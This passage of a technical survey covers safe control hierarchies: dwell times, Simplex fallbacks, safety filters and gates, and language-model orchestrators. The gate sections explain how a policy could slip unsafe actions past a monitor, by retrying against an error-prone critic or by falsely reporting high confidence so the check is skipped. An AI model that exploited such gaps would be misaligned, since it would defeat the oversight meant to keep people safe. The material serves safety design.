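E[ ‖s at next switch‖² ] ≤ α E[ ‖s at this switch‖² ] + noise allowance

where the designer picks α between 0 and 1. To meet it, they assign each state an energy, sᵀPs, which equals the total future cost from that state if noise is ignored. Leaving noise aside, each step removes at least a fraction η of the energy. A sufficient dwell time is then

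ln( ρχ / α ) / ( −ln(1 − η) )

or one step, if that is longer. Here ρ is the ratio between the highest and lowest energy of states of equal size in the present mode, and χ is the same ratio for the next mode. A large ρ means that the state can grow for a while even as its energy falls.

The formula can be very conservative. For the straightening and centring controllers, if the cost per step is x² + y² and α is 0.5, ρ and χ are both about 12.5 and η is about 0.074. The formula then requires 75 steps, although five steps already cut the squared error to 39% of its starting value. If the robot has other work to do, waiting another 70 steps for a guarantee is a long delay.

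At each switch, the algorithm checks whether it has enough data on the current mode to rely on a learned controller. If not, it uses a fallback controller known to stabilise that mode. The algorithm keeps the chosen controller fixed until the next switch and adds small random disturbances to the controller's commands to continue learning. Chekan and colleagues assume that every mode has a fallback and that the initial estimates of the dynamics are close to the truth. Under these assumptions, the safety condition holds with high probability.

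They compare the algorithm's total cost with that of a similar strategy that knows the dynamics. Apart from logarithmic factors, the expected extra cost is at most of the order of

M^(1/4) n^(3/4) + m

where M is the number of modes, n is the number of switches and m is the number of "malignant" switches. A switch is malignant unless the next mode is at least as cheap to control from every state. With 16 times as many switches, the first term per switch halves. But when a supervisor goes back and forth between two modes with different energy functions, at least half the switches are malignant, so the bound on extra cost per switch does not shrink to zero. The algorithm also does not choose the next mode, which is a supervisor's main job. Chekan and colleagues name that choice as a possible extension.

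### Taking over while the fallback can still succeed

A robot that moves at speed v and can brake at a rate b needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. At 2 m/s with brakes of 1 m/s², that is 2 metres. If a safety gate hands control to the fallback 1.5 metres from a wall, the robot hits the wall at 1 m/s. A better fallback, such as a learned recovery policy, would not help, because no policy can brake harder than the brakes allow.

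The gate must also allow for the time until its next check. If it checks every δ seconds and the task policy can accelerate at up to a, the task policy may continue only if the distance to the wall is at least

vδ + ½aδ² + (v + aδ)² / (2b)

The first two terms are the distance covered before the next check, and the last is the braking distance from the speed reached by then. With a and b both at 1 m/s² and a check every 0.1 seconds, the distances are:

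| Speed | Braking distance | Latest safe handover |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.13 m | 0.24 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.50 m | 0.71 m |
| 2 m/s | 2.00 m | 2.41 m |

A gate fixed at 1.5 metres is therefore too late for a fast robot and needlessly early for a slow one.

The same reasoning applies to any system. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a set of recoverable states. From any state in this set, the fallback can keep the system safe and inside the set from then on. The task policy may act only if every state the system could reach before the next check is recoverable. A system that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays in the set, whether the task policy or the fallback is acting. A common way to apply this rule is to shrink the set by a margin based on how much the state can change in one time step, and to switch to the fallback when the system leaves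 the smaller set.

### The Simplex architecture

The trusted fallback goes back to the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues described in 1998 as a way to upgrade control software safely while a system is running. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes the architecture as a high-performance controller, a high-assurance controller and a decision module that switches between them. The decision module gives control to the high-assurance controller when the high-performance controller's action might be unsafe, and switches back when the system is safe and stable. The fallback can be very simple. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from flying into the ground, uses a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre.

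The classic design requires engineers to verify the fallback and the decision module in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof for the fallback with checks while the system runs, so the fallback can be a neural network. In one case study, neural networks provably prevented collisions in groups of simulated F-16 aircraft, even though the controllers occasionally gave unsafe commands.

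Simplex protects against faults in the high-performance controller but not in the fallback or the decision module. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee holds only if both run correctly in every control cycle, so a crash of the underlying operating system can void it. Simplex's performance also depends on how accurately engineers can describe the recoverable set. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that the checks requiring the least computation become too conservative when their safety certificates are restrictive, and the fallback then takes over more often than necessary.

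An abrupt change of controller can also jolt the machine. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) smooths the transition by blending the two controllers' commands. But blending weakens the fallback's command, so the robot may need more distance to stop. If it is 2 metres from the wall and moving at 2 m/s, it needs its full braking of 1 m/s² to stop in time. An equal blend of full braking and no braking gives 0.5 m/s², and stopping then takes 4 metres. A smooth handover therefore has to start earlier.

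### A backup with room to act

Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, apply run-time assurance, the general name for Simplex-like protection, to a policy that chooses both a command and how long to hold it. A long hold saves computation and communication, but the policy can't react until it ends. Before each hold, the safety layer uses a linear model to predict a critical quantity, such as the tilt of a balanced pole:

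predicted tilt = q + τq̇ + ½τ²q̈

where q is the present tilt, q̇ and q̈ are its speed and acceleration, and τ is the length of the hold. If the prediction exceeds a threshold, a precomputed backup controller acts instead, for the shortest permitted time.

For example, suppose the threshold is 6° and the pole is at 3° and falling at 20° per second. Ignoring acceleration, its predicted tilt is 4° after 0.05 seconds and 11° after 0.4 seconds, so the safety layer would allow a 0.05-second hold but replace a 0.4-second one. Haroon and colleagues set the threshold below the angle at which the backup's motor reaches its limit, so that the backup still has its full strength when it takes over.

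They prove that, on the linear model, each backup action keeps the system's energy from rising if the motor stays within its limits and a matrix condition holds. This is weaker than a guarantee on tilt, because the tilt can grow briefly while the energy falls. The condition holds for their pendulum, their pole on a cart and their two-dimensional drone, but not for their three-dimensional drone. On that drone, repeated use of the backup would eventually make errors in the linear model grow by about 19% per step. The learned policy never triggered the backup in the reported tests of that drone, so it kept the drone safe on its own.

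On the three simpler systems, the learned policy held its commands on average 1.45 to 3.51 times as long as a classical rule that computes a safe hold time from the energy. A backup-style controller that held every command for that same average time failed within about 2.4 seconds, so the policy has to shorten its holds when the system is close to danger. The longer holds made control less precise. On the pendulum, a measure of tilt over the episode was 0.605 for the learned policy and 0.026 for the classical rule.

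Training without the safety layer shortened the average time each command was held on all three systems, from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on the pendulum. Haroon and colleagues also replaced the override with a Lagrangian penalty. That version held commands for 21% to 52% less time, and up to 35% of its steps broke the safety rule, but on the three-dimensional drone it worked as well as the override.

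### Limiting how often the learned policy acts

Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026), in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, protect a different property, which is that the system eventually reaches a goal and stays there. Their method, CALF-Wrapper, combines a learned task policy with a fallback that is known to reach the goal but earns less reward. It adds no training. At each step outside the goal, it applies this rule:

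1. If the task policy's critic gives the present state a value at least ν above the stored record, the task policy acts and the new value becomes the record.
2. Otherwise, the task policy acts with a probability that shrinks over time.
3. If neither condition selects the task policy, the fallback acts.

Suppose the value from the delivery robot's critic starts at 10 and can never exceed 13. With ν at 0.5, the value can reach a new high at most six times. If the probability in the second rule starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.99 at each step, that rule selects the task policy about 100 times on average, however long the robot runs. The task policy therefore acts only a finite number of times, after which the fallback keeps control permanently. Malaniya and colleagues use this to prove that the combined system reaches the goal with at least the fallback's guaranteed probability. The two policies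 also cannot alternate forever, so the method needs no minimum dwell time.

The theorem assumes that the critic has an upper limit, which a designer can impose by clipping its output. It also assumes that the fallback can reach the goal from every state, which excludes cases where the fallback takes over too late to succeed. A robot that hits a wall and then drives on to the office would count as a success. Malaniya and colleagues state that the method does not detect or prevent violations of safety constraints.

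Under stronger assumptions, a second theorem bounds the probability that the system gets more than R from the goal during T steps. The bound is (T + 1)Δ/R, where Δ is a bound on the expected distance from the goal. If Δ is 1 metre and T is 99, the bound is at least 1 for any R up to 100 metres, so it is informative only for larger distances.

They tested CALF-Wrapper on four simulated tasks, with 100 trials per setting. In the Guarded setting, the second rule alone would give the task policy about 10% of steps, and in the High setting about 70%. With well-trained task policies, the average returns were as follows, with the share of trials that ended in the goal in brackets:

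| Task | Fallback alone | Guarded | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −373 (100%) | −203 (100%) | −274 (92%) |
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | −763 (100%) | −481 (100%) | −440 (100%) |
| Underwater vehicle | −660 (100%) | −498 (100%) | −522 (100%) |
| Treasure-collecting robot | −30 (100%) | 33 (100%) | 34 (6%) |

The 6% is consistent with the theorem, because the trials ended before the fallback had time to reach the goal. But it shows that a guarantee of eventually reaching the goal can be of little use on a task with a deadline. The Guarded setting reached the goal in every trial, even with poorly trained task policies, but those policies could lower the return. On the underwater task, a poor one reduced the average return from −660 with the fallback alone to −1,889.

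### Interrupting an option or letting it finish

If the supervisor lets each option finish, it switches less often but has to detect danger earlier. A robot moving at 2 m/s that cannot interrupt its corridor policy for half a second travels another metre before it can brake, so the supervisor must refuse the option unless the robot has 3 metres of clear space. If the option runs for two seconds without a check, the robot needs 6 metres. Checking at every step removes most of this extra distance but lets the supervisor switch rapidly back and forth between policies.

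A safety takeover cannot wait for a minimum dwell time to pass, so the designer can allow the takeover at any moment and delay only the return to the task policy. Suppose centring is the robot's task controller and straightening is its fallback. If the fallback may interrupt centring after any number of steps, five steps of straightening per turn are no longer enough, because repeated one-step turns of centring would make the errors grow by 28% per cycle. With six steps, the errors shrink under any pattern of interruptions.

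Stability alone does not ensure progress, because the robot can still repeatedly step towards a crowd and back away. Separate thresholds for taking over and handing back control reduce this. For example, the fallback could take over when the estimated risk exceeds 0.10 and hand back control only when the risk falls below 0.05. The robot then waits further from the crowd, which also gives people time to move, but it loses time whenever the first alarm was false.

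The deliberation cost used in option learning similarly discourages switching for a small gain in reward. It should not apply to safety takeovers, because it would delay them.

A five-step pause after each takeover lowers the delivery robot's return by 0.75 points. With four takeovers on a trip, the corridor's return falls from 10 to 7, the same as the detour's, and with a fifth the detour becomes the better route.

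## When safety can be separated from task performance

Engineers who retrain the delivery robot's corridor policy would like to keep the safety filter they have already checked. Whoever checks the filter would like to do so without studying every policy that may run behind it. Both wishes are about separation, which covers three different claims:

- Training: the task policy can learn from reward alone and still do as well as the best safe policy.
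- Certification: engineers can show that the system is safe by examining only the safety part.
- Replacement: engineers can change the task policy or the safety part without redoing the other.

A design can separate safety from task performance in one sense but not in another. For example, DESTA's safety agent has its own objective, but its forecasts hold only for a particular task policy.

### Training behind a perfect filter

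A theorem about training appears in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, from October 2025. It concerns systems that must never enter certain failure states. The problem is to

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to P( sₜ is not a failure state, for all t ) = 1

Suppose the corridor runs past an open staircase and the only failure is falling down the stairs, leaving out collisions with people for now. Like Simplex, the theorem relies on recoverable states. It uses the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. An action is safe if every state it could lead to is in this set.

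In each of these states, a perfect filter replaces every unsafe action the task policy proposes with a safe one and leaves safe proposals unchanged. The task policy trains with the filter in place, as if the filter were part of the environment, and learns what reward and next state follow from each proposal. Recovery RL's action relabelling records the same information. The task policy receives no safety penalty and no signal that the filter has intervened.

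The theorem guarantees that the system stays in the safe set throughout training, whichever learning algorithm it uses. It also guarantees that an algorithm that converges on ordinary problems with fixed rules and bounded rewards still converges with the filter in place. Finally, it guarantees that if the trained policy is within ε of the best return possible in the filtered environment, the policy and filter together are within ε of the best return of any policy that never fails.

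The proof of the last promise compares two Bellman equations, where φ(s, a) is the action that the filter outputs when the policy proposes a:

with the filter: V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[ V(s′) ] }

safe actions only: V(s) = max over safe a of { r(s, a) + γ E[ V(s′) ] }

The filter turns every proposal into a safe action, and the policy can obtain any safe action by proposing it. Both maxima therefore cover the same set of executed actions, so the equations are identical. Because γ is below 1, they have exactly one solution, so the best achievable values are equal.

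Suppose the robot can pass the stairs at a slow, medium or fast speed. With a slow pass, the trip takes 26 steps and earns 9.1 points. With a medium pass, it takes 22 steps and earns 9.7. A fast pass could send the robot over the edge. If the filter replaces fast with slow, proposing fast earns only 9.1 points, so the policy learns to propose medium. If the filter replaces fast with medium, the policy may keep proposing fast indefinitely, but the robot still passes at medium speed. The best return is 9.7 in both cases.

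The theorem requires the filter, the environment and the reward to stay fixed, and every training episode to start in the safe set. It does not cover a policy trained without the filter and then deployed with it. It also describes only the policy's long-run behavior, not how quickly the policy reaches it.

The result extends to a supervisor that chooses among frozen task policies, because the filtered environment is an ordinary Markov decision process and the theorem of Sutton and colleagues applies to it. The frozen policies still limit how close the supervisor can get to the best safe return.

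### Tests with a simulated car

The researchers tested the idea on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. In one, a car drives to a goal without touching four pillars or crossing a wall. In the other, it drives as fast as it can around a circle inside a wall. They could not compute a perfect filter for a system with at least 40 observed quantities, so they trained a fallback policy and built two approximate filters around it:

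- The value filter uses a learned estimate of whether the system is still safe.
- The rollout filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and allows the action only if the car reaches a safe stop.

With the rollout filter, the car had no violations on either task in five training runs. With the value filter, it had some, but fewer than with CPO, a method that limits expected cost, or with a standard learner whose episodes ended at the first violation. Final returns with both filters were at least as high as with the other two methods. On the circle task, the car also learned faster with the rollout filter, probably because it spent no time on trips that ended at the wall.

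These results support the theorem only loosely because neither filter was perfect. The rollout filter blocks an action whenever its own fallback fails to stop the car, even if a better fallback could. Training the fallback took two million steps, compared with 100,000 for the task policies on one task and 150,000 on the other, and the violation counts cover only the task policies' training. The researchers chose the value filter's threshold separately for each task, partly based on which setting gave the highest return, so that filter was not fully independent of the task.

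### Filters that forbid too much

A filter that blocks some safe actions still prevents failure, but the same proof then shows only that the policy can approach the best return available from the remaining actions, which may be much lower. If the robot's filter kept it at least two metres from any staircase, the robot could not use the corridor and would have to take the detour, which earns 7 points instead of 9.7. Training could not recover the lost 2.7 points, even though the filter would intervene in only one place.

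Filters built from limited data tend to be cautious in this way. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) describes a shield that can run around any learning algorithm. The method computes a new safe set from one dataset and adopts it only if it passes a test on a separate dataset. The permitted actions can therefore change several times during training. Each change alters the task policy's environment, so the convergence guarantee applies only after the last change.

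*FAITH* has a similar limitation. Its task policy learns from return alone, while a safety critic, a backup policy and the filter learn from stored experience, so the task and safety objectives never conflict. But that experience comes from running the task policy, so the filter's training still depends on it. The method keeps old records of unsafe and nearly unsafe moments so that the filter does not forget them as the policy changes.

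### Why an average budget is harder to separate

The theorem requires the risk limit to be zero. Heck and colleagues cite a proof that, when no risk is allowed, a shield can guarantee safety and leave every safe policy unchanged. Their own impossibility result covers every limit strictly between 0 and 1. When the limit is zero, whether an action is acceptable depends only on the states it could lead to, but when the limit is positive, it also depends on how much risk the policy takes elsewhere. For example, under the delivery robot's average budget, whether a corridor trip is acceptable depends on how often the supervisor chooses one.

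A zero limit on all collisions would keep the robot at the depot, so the designer has to define failure more narrowly, for example as touching someone while the robot is moving. The designer also has to assume a top speed for pedestrians. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* reports a test of this kind, in which an agent must avoid being caught by an adversary. The shield assumes the worst possible behaviour from the adversary and allows no risk, but this guarantee depends on how accurately the model describes what the adversary can do.

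### Certifying the gate alone

The theorem on training assumes that a valid filter is already available. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) study what conditions a filter must meet for its safety case to hold whichever policy proposes the actions. Their paper, a draft from September 2026, contains proofs but no experiments. They call anything that proposes actions a generator, so in a hierarchy the supervisor and all its task policies together form one generator. A gate either admits the generator's proposal or gives control to a fallback.

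An action is viable if it keeps the system within its safety rule and leaves the fallback able to take over afterwards. The safety case then needs the following:

1. Before each decision, the gate computes a whole set of admissible actions, with a known limit ᾱ on the chance that the set contains even one nonviable action.
2. The system executes a proposal only if it is in that set, and otherwise uses the fallback. The generator has no other route to the motors and cannot influence the set.
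3. Engineers have shown in advance that viable actions and fallback takeovers keep the system safe, apart from a remaining probability η.

Over T steps, the chance of a violation is then at most

ᾱ₁ + ᾱ₂ + … + ᾱ_T + η

for every generator, including one that tries to cause harm or one that engineers install halfway through a run. A generator can get a nonviable action executed only if the set contains one. Conversely, the worst possible generator picks such an action whenever there is one. The chance that the set contains a nonviable action is therefore exactly the worst-case chance that the gate lets one through. Wan and colleagues do not claim that the first condition is necessary for safety itself, because a nonviable action may turn out to do no harm.

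The bound grows with the number of steps, so the bound per delivery still depends on the task policy. If ᾱ is 0.05% at every step and η is negligible, the bound is 1% for a corridor trip of 20 steps and 2% for a detour of 40. A new policy that pauses and takes 60 steps raises it to 3%, although the gate has not changed.

Simplex meets these conditions when its fallback and switching rule are verified and it observes the full state. A barrier filter also meets them when it has an accurate model and a verified fallback for states where no action satisfies the barrier condition.

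### Testing proposals one at a time

Many gates instead test each proposal with a learned critic or a simulation. Suppose such a test wrongly admits a dangerous action 5% of the time. That figure is correct for a single proposal, but many planners try again after a rejection. If every candidate is dangerous and the test's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through after k attempts is

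1 − 0.95ᵏ

which is 40% for 10 attempts and 92% for 50. The result depends on how the errors are related. If the test is wrong about all the candidates at the same time, the chance stays at 5%. If it is never wrong about two at once, 20 attempts are enough to make an error certain.

SQRL, the earlier method, retries in this way, redrawing actions until one passes its critic. Recovery RL gives control to the recovery policy after a single rejection, so it avoids repeated attempts within a step. Training can still have a similar effect over many steps, because a task policy that earns more reward from wrongly admitted actions learns to propose them more often. A mask over options has the same weakness as retrying. If ten options are dangerous and the critic wrongly passes each 5% of the time, the supervisor has at least one dangerous option available about 40% of the time, again assuming independent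 errors.

The generator may safely help narrow the set of admissible actions, for example by suggesting which ones to consider, but it must not be able to enlarge the set. Wan and colleagues give the example of a gate that skips its check when the generator reports high confidence. A generator that always reports high confidence would then get every proposal through.

### What a clear reading implies

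A gate seldom observes the whole state. Suppose the robot is approaching a doorway where someone may be standing out of sight. Its sensor always reads "clear" when the doorway is empty, but it also reads "clear" one time in five when someone is there. The old corridor policy travels at quiet times, when someone is there on 1% of arrivals. Engineers replace it with a policy that travels at any hour, which raises that figure to 10%.

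With the old policy, the chance that someone is there after a clear reading is

0.01 × 0.2 / ( 0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 ) = 0.2%

With the new policy, the same calculation gives 2.2%. If the operator accepts at most 1%, a gate calibrated on the old policy's trips will still allow trips after a clear reading, at more than twice the accepted risk. The sensor, doorway and gate are unchanged, so the difference comes entirely from when the new policy travels.

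Wan and colleagues warn that a method calibrated on one system's trips may not remain valid for another generator. They therefore base the gate on the sensor's errors. The gate keeps a set of possible states that contains the true state throughout the run with probability at least 1 − Γ, whatever the generator does. It then admits only actions viable in every state in that set. If the gate follows a fixed, deterministic rule, the total risk is at most Γ + η.

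At the doorway, the gate could require three clear readings. If their errors are independent, all three will miss a person who is hidden there 0.8% of the time, regardless of how often people stand there. Three readings taken from the same spot within a second would probably share a blind spot, so the robot may have to move between them. The gate also needs its ranges for all uncertain quantities to be correct at once. With a separate 95% range for each of 13 quantities, the chance that all 13 ranges contain the true values is only 51% if the errors are independent.

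Better rules cannot make up for poor sensors. Let α be the chance that the gate's set includes an unsafe action when someone is in the doorway, and β the chance that the gate refuses to let the robot go forward when the doorway is empty. Let δ measure how different the readings are in the two cases, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. Wan and colleagues prove that

α + β + δ ≥ 1

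With one reading, δ is 0.8. A gate that goes forward on a clear reading then has α = 0.2 and β = 0, which is exactly at the limit. With three independent readings, δ is 0.992 and α can fall to 0.008. If δ is 0, a gate can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. The designer then has to show in advance that nobody can be there, choose an action that is safe whether or not someone is there, such as passing at a crawl, or hand control to the fallback.

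The proofs cover a single gate between the generator and the motors. If a hierarchy has an option shield at the top and an action filter at the bottom, the safety case can rely on the filter alone. The proofs don't cover teams in which each robot has its own gate, because what can be inferred at one gate may depend on what the others do.

### New tasks and learned safety

The first two results both support replacing the task policy. A perfect filter can serve any number of task policies as long as the environment's dynamics and the failure states stay the same. Replacing the filter is less simple. The old task policy remains safe if engineers tighten a valid filter or loosen it correctly, but a tighter filter may lower its return, and the policy may never use the extra freedom of a looser one unless it is retrained.

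Replacement is much harder when the safe behaviour is part of what the task policy learns. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) studied agents that receive a task as input and learn by imitating a teacher. They compared students of a safe teacher with students of a teacher that ignored safety, and measured how closely each student matched its teacher on new tasks.

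Their theory concerns linear systems, in which a matrix Q describes the task by setting the penalty for each kind of deviation. The ordinary controller gives the best average result, while the safe controller gives the best result under the worst disturbances. Each is a function of Q. Its Lipschitz constant, L, is the most that the controller changes per unit of change in the task. A large L generally makes the function harder to learn, because the controllers for two similar tasks can differ a lot. The main theorem is

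L_safe ≥ κ³ / ( ‖A‖ (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖) ) × L_ordinary

Here A describes how the system moves without commands, B describes how commands affect it, and R describes the penalty for using them. The factor κ is at most 1 and depends on how these three matrices relate to one another.

In one dimension, with B and R equal to 1, the multiplier is 1/(6a), where a is the fraction of a deviation that remains after one step without control. If a is 0.1, the safe controller is at least 1.67 times as sensitive to the task. If a is 0.2, the multiplier is 0.83, too low to show that the safe controller is more sensitive. The proof does not apply when a is above about 0.26, so the theorem is strongest for systems that need little control. The proof also requires the system's matrices to be symmetric and to commute, which means that multiplying them in either order gives the same result. In simulations, Slutzky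 and colleagues found the safe controller more sensitive even where these conditions failed.

They then trained students in three settings. In the first two, the error is the squared difference between the student's and teacher's outputs, as a percentage of the squared size of the teacher's output. In the third, it is the share of the student's actions that did not exactly match the teacher's.

| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
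|---|---|---|---|
| Linear control | Safe | 0.02% | 40.2% |
| Linear control | Ignores safety | 0.01% | 0.3% |
| Quadcopter | Avoids no-go zones | 0.006% | 1.4% |
| Quadcopter | Withstands gusts | 0.007% | 1.9% |
| Quadcopter | Ignores safety | 0.003% | 0.2% |
| Customer records | Safe | 16.5% | 25.9% |
| Customer records | Ignores safety | 15.8% | 16.9% |

The quadcopter trained on 30 target positions and was tested on 10 new ones. In the customer-records setting, a small language model, LLaMA-3.2-1B, learned to imitate GPT-5.2 on 24 kinds of task in a web application and was then tested on 6 new kinds. The safe teacher had instructions, for example, to warn the user before saving personal data or entering a phone number without ten digits. The student was not given these instructions and had to learn the behaviour from examples.

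The table reports how well students copied their teachers, but not how many accidents they had. A quadcopter with a 1.4% error might still avoid every no-go zone. In the customer-records test, a warning with the right meaning but different words counted as an error. The safe teacher's extra steps made up about 12% of its actions. If its student got all of those wrong and otherwise did as well as the other student, the student's error on new tasks would be about 27%, close to the reported figure. The failure may therefore lie mostly in the warnings, and some of it may be due to wording.

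The study also covers only imitation, with task skill and safety in the same network, and does not test an agent behind a separate gate. The quadcopter's no-go zones were in the same places for every target, so a filter that blocked entry to them would not need the target as an input or have to learn anything new when the target changed. But a task policy that has learned to fly around the zones has to work out a new safe route for each target.

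### Adding a policy under an old supervisor

The results of Slutzky and colleagues suggest that a supervisor's good record with its old task policies is weak evidence about a new one. Engineers have to test the new policy's safety separately, even if it completes its task well. How much else they must redo depends on the design:

| Design | Task training on reward alone | Safety part certified alone | New task policy, same safety part |
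|---|---|---|---|
| Price per collision | No | No | No |
| Mask over options | Yes | Not without the task policies | Needs new safety estimates |
| Recovery RL | Yes | No, its critic predicts both policies together | Needs a new check |
| DESTA | Yes | No | Worked in tests, without a guarantee |
| *FAITH* | Yes | No, its filter learns from the policy's data | Needs a new check |
| Verified gate and fallback | Yes, behind the gate | Yes | Yes, if dynamics and failure states are unchanged |

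Only the last design satisfies all three claims, and its task policy reaches the best safe return only if the gate allows every safe action. HMARL-CBF nearly satisfies them because its skills contain barriers. However, a network learns the barriers' parameters, so engineers would have to check these parameters for each new skill.

Even with a verified gate, the supervisor must keep average collisions within the limit. Suppose engineers replace the robot's detour with a courtyard policy that takes 28 steps, earns 8.8 points and has 0.015 expected collisions. The courtyard policy is within the limit of 0.02 on its own. But if the supervisor keeps taking the corridor on three trips in seven, expected collisions rise to 0.0257 per delivery. To meet the limit, the supervisor has to reduce the corridor's share to one trip in five, which gives an average return of 9.04.

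## Language-model orchestrators as supervisors

Developers also build hierarchies of this kind from language models. A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a database or an email account, and an orchestrator is a model that divides a task among several such agents. Suppose the delivery robot brings a parcel back because the office has moved, and the operator hands the problem to an orchestrator. It can assign a records agent to find the new address, a messaging agent to write to the customer, and a planning agent to book another trip. Based on their results, it either assigns more work or ends the run with an answer.

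### How the parts correspond

| Robot hierarchy | Language-model system |
|---|---|
| Supervisor | Orchestrator |
| State | The request and a written history of choices and results |
| Task policy | An agent, usually with frozen weights |
| Option | An agent together with the subtask assigned to it |
| Initiation set | Rules on which agents may take which kinds of subtask |
| Termination condition | The agent returns a result or reaches a limit |
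| Safety filter | Permission checks on the agent's requests |

A language-model orchestrator differs in several ways from a supervisor that chooses among task policies. It writes each subtask in ordinary language, so it has an unlimited number of options, and, as with subgoals, engineers cannot test them all in advance. For example, an agent that can edit a records database is nearly harmless when the subtask is to find one address, but it could ruin the database if the subtask is to correct every matching record.

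Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, also points out that an orchestrator may create new agents during a run, whereas work on options usually defines them in advance. Moonshot reports that it used reinforcement learning to train its Kimi K2.5 orchestrator to manage up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps. For K2.6, it reports 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps. Nobody has independently reproduced the training, and Zhang treats the figures as company claims.

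The theorem that makes the supervisor's problem a semi-Markov decision process assumes a fixed set of options, so it does not carry over directly. Zhang instead defines value on a record G of everything that has happened so far, including each choice, message, tool call and result:

V(Gₜ) = E[ rₜ + γ V(Gₜ₊₁) ]

This equation resembles the Bellman equation, except that the record grows at every step and gains new branches when the orchestrator creates agents. Zhang uses the equation for bookkeeping and does not prove whether a learner can solve it.

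An orchestrator's agents also often run at the same time, while a robot's supervisor gives control to one task policy at a time. Two agents that are safe alone can conflict when they run together, for example if the messaging agent promises the customer Tuesday while the planning agent moves the trip to Thursday.

The cost signal is the hardest part to match. Collisions are easy to count, but in the operator's office, harm could mean a leaked address, a deleted record or an unapproved refund. These differ in severity, and some are discovered only weeks later. The operator can't set a cost budget until they decide what counts as one unit of harm.

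### Five decisions, one of them untrained

Zhang divides orchestration into five decisions:

- when to create an agent;
- which agent gets a subtask;
- how agents communicate;
- how to combine their results;
- when to stop.

The survey covers 84 works published or posted by 4 May 2026, half of them reinforcement-learning methods. Zhang found none that explicitly trains the decision to stop. The collection is hand-picked, so such a method could exist outside it. The gap is still worrying, because an orchestrator that stops too late gives its agents more chances to do harm, while stopping too early may leave a customer's record half edited.

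Learning any of these decisions from ordinary runs is difficult. Suppose an orchestrator adds a checking agent only on hard tasks. Runs with the checker succeed 60% of the time and runs without it 80%, so the checker looks harmful. Yet the same hard tasks might have succeeded only 50% of the time without it. The designer could not estimate that rate from the logs alone, because they contain no hard task that went unchecked. Zhang argues more generally that ordinary runs do not reveal the effect of creating an agent at a given moment unless the orchestrator sometimes makes the other choice from a comparable history, or the designer adds assumptions.

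Credit is harder to assign in long runs. If a single reward at the end covers hundreds of decisions, each decision's contribution is hard to tell from noise. Only 8 of the 84 works assign credit to the orchestrator's decisions, compared with 23 that assign it to individual agents.

### Comparing choices from the same history

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *E³-ORCH*, address the comparison problem by restarting runs from the middle. Their orchestrator is a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The agents below it, called executors, stay frozen. For each executor, it reads a short profile of abilities, cost and tools. It then works in rounds:

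1. The orchestrator proposes a milestone, an intermediate objective specific enough to check.
2. It writes a plan that splits the milestone into subtasks, states which ones depend on others and assigns each to an executor.
3. The executors carry out the subtasks, with independent ones running in parallel.
4. The orchestrator reads the combined results and either starts another round or answers.

In this workflow, the orchestrator chooses again only after the third step, so it cannot interrupt an executor that is doing something dangerous. Training updates the milestone and plan decisions directly, while the decision to stop improves only as a side effect, which fits Zhang's finding.

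For each training question, the method samples several complete runs. It then picks random milestones and plans from those runs, keeps everything that came before each one, and generates a new decision and continuation. In the parcel example, training could keep the history up to the point where the records agent found two possible addresses, then compare asking the customer with searching a second database. This is practical for a maths problem or a simulated shop, but not after a real email has gone out, because the earlier state can't be restored.

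Each decision earns three rewards. The performance reward uses the number of continuations, n, and the number that ended in a correct answer, k. It treats the decision's true success rate as uncertain and asks how likely that rate is to beat the rate of an imaginary decision that failed n times out of n:

reward = P( ψ₁ > ψ₀ ), with ψ₁ ~ Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1) and ψ₀ ~ Beta(1, n + 1)

The beta distribution is a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability. The formula gives these values:

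| Correct continuations | Success rate | Performance reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 0% | 0.500 |
| 1 of 1 | 100% | 0.833 |
| 2 of 4 | 50% | 0.917 |
| 4 of 4 | 100% | 0.996 |

A decision that worked twice in four attempts therefore scores higher than one that worked in its only attempt, because there is stronger evidence that it can work. The reward flattens quickly as attempts accumulate. With eight continuations, four successes score 0.985 and eight score almost exactly 1, so the raw reward barely separates a choice that fails half the time from one that always works, though later rescaling can widen the gap.

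The cost reward compares a decision with its siblings, the alternatives generated from the same history:

( average sibling cost − own cost ) / standard deviation of sibling costs

The completeness reward is 1 if the decision is well formed and the system can execute it, and 0 otherwise. Training rescales each reward separately, by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, and then adds the results with weights:

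A = λ_perf A_perf + λ_cost A_cost + λ_comp A_comp

The weight λ_cost penalizes spending at a fixed rate, whereas the Lagrangian method adjusts its multiplier to meet a budget.

### What the branching method achieved

Liu and colleagues tested the orchestrator on seven benchmarks, first with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the executor and then with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. AIME and MATH500 are mathematics tests, ALFWorld is a simulated household and WebShop a simulated shop. GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam test research and expert knowledge. Scores are percentages:

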